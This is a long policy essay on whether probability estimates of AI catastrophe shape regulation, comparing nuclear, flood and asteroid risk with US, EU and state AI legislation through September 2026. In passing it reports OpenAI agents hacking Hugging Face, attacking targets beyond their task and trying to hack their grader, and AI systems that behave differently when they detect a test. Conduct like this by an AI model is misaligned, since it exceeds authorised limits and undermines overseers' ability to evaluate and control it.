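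For decades, the law also set standards for water levels rather than for the probability of flooding, even though a dike can collapse before the water reaches its top. The standards began to limit the probability of flooding itself in 2017. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* cites an estimate of actual flood risk, around 1 in 100 a year, as part of the reason for the reform.

The trade publication Dutch Water Sector reported that the dikes had to meet the new standards by 2050, as part of a flood and fresh water programme estimated to cost €20 billion. Six decades after the 1953 flood, the government had set aside €1 billion a year. The numerical standards may have preserved the political will for this spending, although they did not create it. They probably helped to keep the money coming because officials could use them to show which dikes fell short, long after most voters had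 forgotten the flood.

### Asteroids

Asteroids are the best example of a government acting on a probability without waiting for a disaster. Astronomers estimate how often large impacts happen by extrapolating from small ones. For example, if a tenfold increase in energy made an impact eight times rarer, and a one-megaton impact happened once a century, a 1,000-megaton impact would happen about once in 51,000 years.

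Telescopes provide a separate check, because astronomers can use them to count large asteroids. *The Spaceguard Survey*, a study that Congress requested in 1991, estimated that about 2,000 objects more than a kilometre wide came near Earth's orbit, and that one hit Earth less than once every 100,000 years on average. Scientists can also estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, data from nuclear tests help show how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

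Probability was part of the political argument from the start. The House science committee discussed the chances of an impact in its 1991 and 1994 statements, which NASA republished. But the committee also saw a vivid demonstration in 1994, when a comet hit Jupiter, and NASA recalls that the committee then pressed it to act.

Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide, and the agency had nearly done so by 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*. A bill, the *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (House Committee on Science, 2005), called for a wider search, and Congress set a new target of finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Mark (2009) reported in *No Funds Existing for Deadly Asteroid Discovery* that Congress had still not funded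 the work four years after setting the target.

Even a well-founded probability and a law did not guarantee funding for the asteroid survey, although the survey threatened no businesses. Limits on AI would cost powerful companies a great deal, and those companies would oppose them harder than anyone opposed the survey.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 later tested how governments respond when a probability suddenly rises. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, and astronomers first put its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 at about 0.05%. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and scientists, had already agreed to warn governments about any object over 10 metres wide whose chance of impact passed 1%. It issued that warning on 29 January 2025 in *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (IAWN, 2025), which gave a 1.3% chance.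 This was IAWN's first warning outside an exercise, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA.

The probability kept rising, which can happen even when the first estimate is sound. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 100 times as wide as Earth, so the chance of a hit is 1%. New observations then rule out half of the line. If Earth is in the remaining half, the chance doubles to 2%; otherwise it falls to zero. Paul Chodas, who runs NASA's centre for tracking such objects, predicted in January that the actual figure could reach 4% or 5%, and hoped it would then drop to zero.

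On 18 February 2025, NASA's centre put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at 3.1%, a European Space Agency centre at 2.8% and an Italian group at 2.3%. The estimates were close because the groups used much the same observations, though their methods differed. Within a week, more observations had cut the chance to 0.004%, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). A small chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon remained until *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) ruled it out using space telescope measurements.

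Preparation made the response to 2024 YR4 much easier. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) reports that astronomers were far less organised in 2004, when the estimated chance of the larger asteroid Apophis hitting Earth reached almost 3%. By 2025 they had agreed what each level of risk should trigger, so they did not have to debate whether a 1% chance was worth reporting.

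Even so, the agreed response required little action, and the warning threshold had not given governments a way to deflect 2024 YR4. Borzych explains that the asteroid also met the threshold for planning a space mission, but that this threshold was only guidance and the space agencies decided to wait for more observations. Waiting was reasonable, with almost eight years left before the possible impact and better data due within weeks. But the NASA engineer Brent Barbee concluded that a spacecraft could not have been built with existing technology in time for the earliest useful launch, in December 2025.

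### What AI has in common with these dangers

Public bodies produced or commissioned the main estimates in all three fields. A p(doom) usually comes from one person's judgement, and the differences go further than that:

| | Reactors | Dutch floods | Asteroids | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main push for rules | Three Mile Island | The 1953 flood | Scientists' warnings and the comet on Jupiter | Experts' warnings and recent incidents |
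| Failure data | Records of pumps, valves and other parts | Tides since 1888 | Thousands of small impacts | Failures of today's systems |
| Model | Event and fault trees | Tide statistics and building costs | Orbits and impact energy | No accepted model |
| Agreed number | Safety goals of 1986 | Legal standards, up to one in 10,000 a year | 1% for a warning | None |
| Who acts on it | A regulator that licenses plants | National government | Space agencies and the United Nations | New and scattered agencies |

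For reactors and floods, a disaster created the political will, and numbers mostly shaped the rules that followed. The asteroid case shows that a probability can help create some political will by itself, at least when the response costs little and the science is hard to dispute. Three examples can't establish a general pattern, especially since all of them ended with numerical rules. Including dangers that governments ignored despite good estimates would make numbers seem even less effective at creating political will, but successful early rules are easy to overlook because no disaster followed.

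AI could come to share some of these conditions. Incidents like the hacking by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 provide failure data that engineers could use to estimate how often an agent escapes a particular safeguard, much as they estimate how often a valve sticks. It would then make sense for officials to apply the NRC's compromise of 1979 to AI and compare safeguards without trusting anyone's estimate of the total risk. But nobody has records of how a superintelligence fails. Some AI systems also behave differently when they detect a test, whereas observing an asteroid doesn't change its course.

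An agreed limit and a regulator are easier to establish than a credible way to estimate the risk, because a legislature can create both without a scientific breakthrough. Dutch politicians judged how much safety to pay for when they chose a limit of one in 10,000, and a legislature could make the same judgement about AI today. But until there is a credible way to estimate the risk, the regulator could not tell whether a company had met the limit.

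Regulation usually follows disaster, but people who fear extinction from AI have a strong argument against relying on that sequence. The Dutch closed the gaps in their dikes before the next winter and built better defences because most of the country had survived. After an extinction, nobody would be left to respond. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk, it may be too late. If governments demand the kind of evidence they had for reactors and floods, they will get it for every danger except extinction, which matters most.

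This is a good argument for acting early. The asteroid survey shows that governments sometimes do, but not that a probability will persuade them to. A smaller accident might, since Three Mile Island changed American policy even though nobody died. But a small AI accident that frightens people may not happen in time.

Early estimates can be useful even if they persuade no one at first. Wemelsfelder's tide statistics did not get the dikes raised in 1939, but they helped the mathematicians recommend a height in only about two months in 1953. If researchers work out now which AI safeguards fail, and how often, a legislature could likewise act faster after a serious but survivable accident.

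## How legislators and regulators have treated AI risk probabilities

Between 2023 and August 2026, some lawmakers asked experts for a p(doom), and a few quoted one in a speech or a bill, but no major legislature set a limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. The laws that passed refer mostly to the size of a possible disaster or to what an AI system can do. American regulators took seven years to settle their safety goals for nuclear reactors, even though engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed, and lawmakers have no comparable records for AI.

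### Asking officials and experts for a number

In November 2023 a podcast host asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for her p(doom). Khan said she had to stay an optimist and put it at about 15%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that her answer bewildered experts. They would call someone a techno-optimist only at a p(doom) of about 0.015%, a thousandth of Khan's figure. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and that policymakers then turn these back into vague fears.

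Khan may have been comparing herself with other people in the debate, many of whom gave higher numbers. Even so, her answer counts somewhat against the idea that a large probability creates political will. In Jones's model of government spending, a 10% risk would justify spending almost 40% of national income to reduce it, yet a senior official gave a higher figure and called it good news. Two months later the FTC began an inquiry into big technology companies' investments in AI developers, but it was about competition. The agency had no power over extinction risks, so this doesn't show that Khan ignored her estimate, which got only as far as a public statement on the ladder of political will.

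Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised a series of AI Insight Forums at which senators heard from invited specialists. The forum on 6 December 2023 was about "doomsday scenarios". People in the room told reporters that Schumer began by asking every participant for a p(doom), according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). The answers varied widely, and some people declined to answer. One participant found the exchange "kind of surreal". Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but wouldn't give a number himself.

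The question doesn't appear in the prepared text of his remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023). He promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and asked for specific policies. The experts agreed on little in their written statements. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023), writing for a technology think tank, called it misleading to claim that AI developers were playing God.

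Afterward Schumer said that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected, and Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reports that he found the panel fairly calm. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he concluded that Congress needed to set guardrails to prevent a race to the bottom and that the government should support research on alignment. At another forum that afternoon, he found agreement that the country should invest more in AI for defence. The following May, Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation outside defence. On risk, they advised concentrating on what AI systems could do.

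A politician who hears many incompatible probabilities can remember whichever one he likes, but Schumer seems to have remembered the general mood of the forum instead. Asking the experts Lohn's extra questions, about how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, might have helped him understand why they disagreed. The forum showed that a p(doom) can get a powerful senator's attention, which is only a first step toward regulation.

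### What members of Congress did with experts' warnings

Senators had already taken seriously warnings about AI that gave no percentages. At a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei testified that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Principles for Regulation*, 2023). When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the witnesses whether they would favour a reporting requirement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said "absolutely" and Amodei said it made sense (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wondered whether Congress would "actually do anything" (*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*).

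That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law that would require companies to get a licence for advanced AI models. Congress didn't pass it, but the two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, had agreed on a strict remedy within weeks of hearing about a specific danger.

Other members became more sceptical. Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called for regulation in 2023, saying that advanced AI had "freaked out" even him. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he was no longer convinced that Congress had to regulate AI strictly. He told Politico that perhaps people should be scared of advanced models, but that fear alone did not justify a law, and he wanted to know which danger a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, said that more members now openly doubted the danger. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists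 gains the upper hand* reports that he had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, so lobbying may explain part of the change.

Lieu was asking for something closer to the detailed disaster stories that Carpenter and colleagues want insurers to assess. A probability wouldn't have answered him, because someone who learns that the chance of catastrophe is 10% still doesn't know whether to regulate laboratories, data centres or the release of models.

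By 2025 many members of Congress were more interested in beating China than in AI safety. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi complained that senators and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, spent almost the whole session on whether to block AI regulation, and that nobody treated AI as more than an important tool. In June the House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025). But the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, announced a bill there that would require human-level AI to be aligned with human values. According to Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, he said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe".

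In September 2025, at an event in Washington, Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, although he said he hated the term p(doom). The remark made a headline in Axios (*Amodei on AI*, 2025), but there is little sign that Congress used the number. Later that month, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. They wanted the government to gather evidence about the probability, which repeating Amodei's estimate would not do.

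### A percentage in a bill

Bernie Sanders's March 2026 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), includes in its findings Geoffrey Hinton's statement that AI has a "10 to 20 percent chance" of wiping out humanity. The statement is ninth in a list of ten items about business leaders and scientists, most of which concern jobs.

The bill would halt construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed laws that required the government to approve AI products as "safe and effective" before their release, gave workers a share of the profits, and prevented new data centres from raising people's electricity bills. None of these conditions includes a probability, so the officials who approved products would have to decide how much risk of extinction was compatible with "safe".

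The bill is on the third rung of the ladder, and WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. It is also hard to credit Hinton's number with getting it even that far. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Sanders's office, the bill's House sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, mentions an "existential harm" but focuses on surveillance, sexual deepfakes and the cost of electricity.

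In late April Sanders asked four academics at a Capitol Hill event whether Hinton was exaggerating. The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Tegmark said the risk was probably a lot higher than 20% without regulation. He cited a paper he had recently published at a leading AI conference, presumably his study of AI overseers, which doesn't estimate the total risk. David Krueger put the risk above 50% if nobody acted. He added that Hinton's own estimate was nearer 50%, but that Hinton had lowered it out of respect for other experts' opinions.

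Krueger also said that most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad, although in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, at most about half of respondents gave a chance that high. The two Chinese panellists, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, agreed that the danger was serious but gave no probabilities. Xue said the great uncertainty about AI risks was one reason international efforts had achieved so little.

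The critics Pekingnology mentions attacked the cooperation with China but did not dispute Hinton's number. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Someone can accept a 20% risk and still agree with Bessent if they think a Chinese superintelligence would be more dangerous than an American one. Raising the estimate to 50% wouldn't change their mind. They would need evidence that the system would be about equally dangerous whoever built it, or that China would keep an agreement.

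Many of their colleagues had more immediate worries. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, published by Representative Min's office, reports that House members who met in April 2026 discussed the use of chatbots with sensitive government data, fake pornography and the possibility of an AI system refusing a military order. By August, after OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, members were asking the Speaker for hearings. Their letter, published by Representative Casar's office, cited recent incidents and the threat of mass unemployment, and urged Congress to act before an incident led to "a much larger catastrophe".

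### Leaders who acted without a number

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk, which contains no probability, to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel of experts on AI.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech the next month. He said humanity could lose control of AI only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet. But he announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and Britain had already committed £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute.

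The British response is on the fourth rung, above Sanders's bill, because it involved public money. It shows that a government can fund work on a danger its leader calls unlikely without first agreeing on how unlikely it is. It doesn't prove that words persuade governments better than numbers, since Sunak, unlike Sanders, had a legislative majority.

### What the laws measure

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take a similar definition from an international safety standard, but point out that frontier AI changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus. The main rules for frontier AI are precise about severity at most, and leave the probability vague or let the company choose how to express it:

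| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | No fixed figure |
| Dangerous capabilities | The company sets and explains its own thresholds | The company describes its tests | The company sets measurable risk levels based on capabilities |
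| Probability | The risk must be "foreseeable and material" | The risk must not be "unreasonable" | The company estimates it, in numbers or words |

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

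The EU code comes closest to requiring a p(doom). Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. They may express the probability as a range of percentages or with a word such as "unlikely", which leaves officials guessing what probability is meant, as Sherman Kent's readers had to in 1951.

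The AI Act also requires companies to estimate the likelihood of harm from "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets hired. Fry (2025) objects in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that for some AI technologies, nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of possible harms. Requiring estimates for these technologies may produce paperwork that looks more scientific than it is.

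A drafter could reasonably prefer the size of a disaster to its probability, because a court can count 50 deaths but can't easily show that a company's estimate was wrong. Suppose the company puts the risk of a disaster at 1% a year and a critic says 5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% if the company is right and 60% if the critic is, so ten such years would do little to show who was right. If a disaster did happen, the company could still say that its estimate was correct and it had been unlucky.

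Capabilities are also easier to test than probabilities. An evaluator can find out now whether a model gives a beginner usable instructions for making a nerve agent, but not how many beginners will try. A legislature that wanted to write a probability into law would first have to choose between estimates like Ball's 0.01% and Tegmark's 90%. The greatest political advantage of leaving the probability out is probably that legislators who fear extinction can vote for the same bill, with a threshold of 50 deaths, as those who find the idea absurd.

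These laws still require judgements about probability. If the legislature doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material" or "unreasonable", a judge will eventually have to decide.

Binding rules are the strongest form of political response, but these are fairly weak. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and the strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so each fine is less than 0.2% of revenue for those companies. An opinion column in The Progressive criticizes California for giving companies 15 days to report an AI catastrophe and for giving no public body the power to then shut the system down. In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to override state AI laws altogether.

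### The thresholds companies choose

SB 53 and the EU code both rely on safety frameworks that companies write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by the non-profit SaferAI, compared twelve of them with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to each of the 65 criteria would reach 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow their management structures from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still at an early stage.

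Most thresholds require a company to have a certain safeguard if its model has a certain dangerous ability. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic didn't have to estimate the chance that anyone would use such a weapon.

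Some frameworks contain percentages, but not for the chance of a catastrophe. In its 2025 framework, Elon Musk's company xAI said it would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. Outsiders can easily check whether a model meets that limit, but they can't work out how the chance of a catastrophe changes when the score falls from 50% to 40%.

SB 53 may discourage companies from setting numerical risk thresholds. A company risks a fine if it violates its own framework, although SaferAI notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Prosecutors could much more easily catch a company that broke a promise to pause at a 1% risk than one that broke a promise to consider a pause "as appropriate", and SaferAI found language like the latter in most frameworks. Several companies also judge their own risk relative to their competitors',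 so the whole industry could become less careful without any company violating its framework.

### Estimating the harm from particular attacks

Regulators can get more useful numbers from models of specific dangers. In 2025 researchers at SaferAI built nine such models for cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps, asked experts how much AI would help with each one, and linked the answers to AI systems' scores on hacking tests. They also had language models play the part of experts. In simplified form, the expected loss in a year is

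attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

AI could increase all four factors. If it raised each by only half, the expected loss would be about five times as large (1.5⁴). A regulator could use such a model to find out which one matters most, and so decide whether to spend money on protecting hospitals' computers or on stopping chatbots from writing malicious code.

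The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of specialists provides a rough estimate of what safeguards are worth in biology. In its scenario where AI makes influenza virus easier to produce, stronger AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders cut the chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 from 1.25% to 0.4%. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, preventing them would be worth about $12 billion in that year alone, far more than DNA companies would probably spend on screening orders.

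The inputs are still largely opinions, but cyberattacks happen every day, so people can compare those opinions with events much sooner than they can check a forecast of extinction. Loss of control is harder to model this way because nobody can count attackers that would be systems that don't exist yet.

### The case for numerical limits

SaferAI wants companies to state the maximum risk they accept as a probability and a severity of harm. Outsiders could then see how much risk a company accepts when it chooses its safeguards, and could easily tell if it later relaxed its limit.

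Officials can apply a limit without measuring the probability of disaster directly. In one of Fry's examples, European meat inspectors look for bacteria such as *Salmonella* instead of calculating the chance that a carcass will kill somebody. For AI, a regulator could start from an acceptable probability of disaster and work out how well a safeguard has to perform in tests.

Suppose 20 people a year try to use an AI model to cause a mass poisoning, and each has a 2% chance of success. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the legislature will accept a 1% chance, the safeguards have to stop about 97.5% of the attempts, which testers can check. Drafters could put the 97.5% in the rules and explain how they calculated it.

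Drafters hesitate because the calculation depends on the number of attackers. If there are 200 such people instead of 20, the safeguards have to stop 99.75% of the attempts. Intelligence agencies may have no idea which figure is closer, and the company would argue for 20. Russell's far stricter limit on losing control avoids this dispute by requiring the company to prove its case. But a legislature that wants companies to keep releasing today's models, with better safeguards, would have to choose a number of attackers and revise it as evidence came in.

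## The response in Washington to the 10 percent warning of September 2026

By September 2026, members of Congress had been hearing estimates of p(doom) for almost three years and had done little with them. That month two Anthropic researchers posted warnings on X within a day of each other, and only one of the warnings included a probability. By the end of the week, dozens of lawmakers were promoting plans to regulate AI.

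### Two posts and their headlines

Jacob Coxon announced on Tuesday 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. In a thread that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints at length, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He didn't say how likely this was. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but kept going because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

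Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and gave an estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He added that the risk from present models was low. He feared superintelligence that comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Financial Express stressed that the estimate was his personal view, not an Anthropic forecast, and that no hard data supported it.

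Coxon's thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. But CBS News led with Hubinger's number in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and the L.A. Times asked whether there was "really a 10% chance". That question understated Hubinger's claim, because he had written "more than 10%", which is consistent with a private estimate of 11% or of 60%.

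Some coverage also conflated the two posts. In the full International Business Times headline, a researcher warns of extinction by 2030. Coxon gave that date without a probability, while Hubinger's probability covers the years to 2036. A reader who combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability would have a claim that neither man made.

### What lawmakers cited

The first responses in Congress came on Wednesday 9 September. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report, and International Business Times describe what members did and the reasons they gave:

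| Member of Congress | Response that week | What they pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | Promoted a bill on catastrophic risks | Coxon's thread, and an older estimate from Elon Musk |
| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | Invited colleagues to a private briefing | A poll in favour of banning superintelligence |
| Amy Klobuchar, Democratic senator | Called for action "now" on the same bill as Cruz | Nuclear and biological threats |
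| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | Told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating it | OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face |
| Richard Blumenthal, Democratic senator | Wrote to OpenAI for information | The same hack |
| Ted Lieu, Democratic representative | Urged Congress to pass his "kill switch" bill | Coxon's post |
| Lori Trahan, Democratic representative | Told Congress to "get off the sidelines" | Resignations, and models breaking out of labs |

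Several other members of Congress gave more general reasons for acting. According to The Indian Express, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for a new agency like the ones that oversee nuclear energy and aircraft, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, also a Democrat, called for urgent safety talks with China.

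None of these eleven people mentioned Hubinger's figure in the statements reporters published. Some had surely seen it, since most news stories quoted both posts, but they evidently didn't think it was the best way to make their case.

Cruz was the only one to use a probability. He said on television that the thread had reminded him of asking Musk, on his podcast the year before, for the odds that AI destroys humanity. Musk said 10% to 20%, and Cruz remembered his reaction as "holy crap". This is decent evidence that a senator can remember a probability, but weaker evidence that it moves him to act, because he told the story a year later, after reading a thread that didn't contain one.

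Lieu had changed his position more visibly. In 2024 he had asked which danger a strict law would prevent, and he seems to have found an answer when OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. After that admission, in July 2026, he and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep a way to shut their systems down. He called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" in favour of the bill.

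### The president, the Speaker and the doubters

On Thursday reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He worried instead that the United States might lose its lead over China, which he put at about a year. The following Monday he wrote a series of posts calling the fear of AI destroying the world a hoax. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* quotes him describing himself as "the Hoax Buster".

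House Speaker Mike Johnson was more cautious than dismissive. A group of Democrats had asked him to keep the House in session until it passed safeguards. *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, Formosa Deportiva's copy of a CNBC report, reports that he replied on television that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race to China. The House had one week left before it recessed for the midterm elections.

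Trump rejected the danger outright, Johnson worried more about a different one, and neither offered a lower probability than Hubinger's. Better evidence for the 10% estimate would therefore probably not have changed either man's answer.

Others questioned the motives behind the warnings. The thread had alarmed Cruz, but he and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts by people asking whether Coxon was coordinating with non-profits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Some cynics told the L.A. Times that the big AI companies wanted rules that would keep out new competitors.

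As in the July focus groups, not everyone treated a warning from inside an AI company as an admission. Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat who was President Obama's chief of staff, did. He told AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* that he had never known an industry to ask for oversight, and that Washington was "pushing an open door". Trump also found it unusual for an industry to ask for regulation, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

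Critics also objected to the estimate itself. Scribner wrote that there was no scientific way to determine the odds. Optimists in the L.A. Times argued that a hostile AI would still need people to build things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attempts easy to stop. They added that most predicted disasters, such as the Y2K computer bug, never happened because people fixed the problem in time. Y2K is an odd example for opponents of regulation, since governments and companies spent years repairing their computers because they took the warning seriously.

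### Amodei's call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and the story moved from one researcher's fears to the policy of a whole industry. Amodei wrote that companies had to slow how fast they make AI more capable, so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

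Amodei had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25% a year earlier, but he based his argument on a more specific danger. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Legislators could see within a year whether he was right.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work on its premises with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement that included China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to begin without waiting for Congress because laws take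 time.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI quickly agreed with him. John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, said he spoke to Klobuchar that night about how to advance their bill. AI companies' shares fell around the world on Monday. China was less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

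Hubinger's post may have led Amodei to publish his essay sooner, since it came from his own staff four days earlier. But the essay's main idea dates back to at least July, when more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Amodei's title repeats their phrase. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed a coordinated slowdown that month, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

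### The Senate bill

The proposal with the best chance of becoming law that year was a bill by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz. It revised one that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that the senators might introduce the new bill as early as the following week.

The drafts would have imposed a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer to be able to challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

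A later version would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, and send in government auditors. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not establish what would count as "reasonable". A court would probably have had to decide, as with California's "foreseeable and material" risk.

Cruz and Klobuchar described the bill as a response to nuclear and biological threats, in which a person uses AI to build a weapon. Hubinger's 10% referred to a superintelligence that nobody can control. A duty to prevent catastrophes might cover both, depending on how the senators defined "catastrophe". But if his estimate had been driving the negotiations, they would probably have named loss of control first.

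The momentum lasted about a day. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go. The following Monday, Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules, because existing powers were enough. By 16 September, the chance to act before the elections had almost gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz said that he was frustrated, but that the parties had not reached an agreement.

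Other proposals faced the same legislative calendar. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a kill switch measure that needed unanimous consent in the Senate, so one objection could stop it. Don Beyer, a Democrat and a leader of the congressional caucus on AI, thought several bills already had enough support to pass and blamed the leadership for holding them up. If he was right, more alarm among ordinary members would have made little difference. Regulation also depended on the political will of the few people who decided what came to a vote, who in September 2026 were Johnson and, through his veto, Trump.

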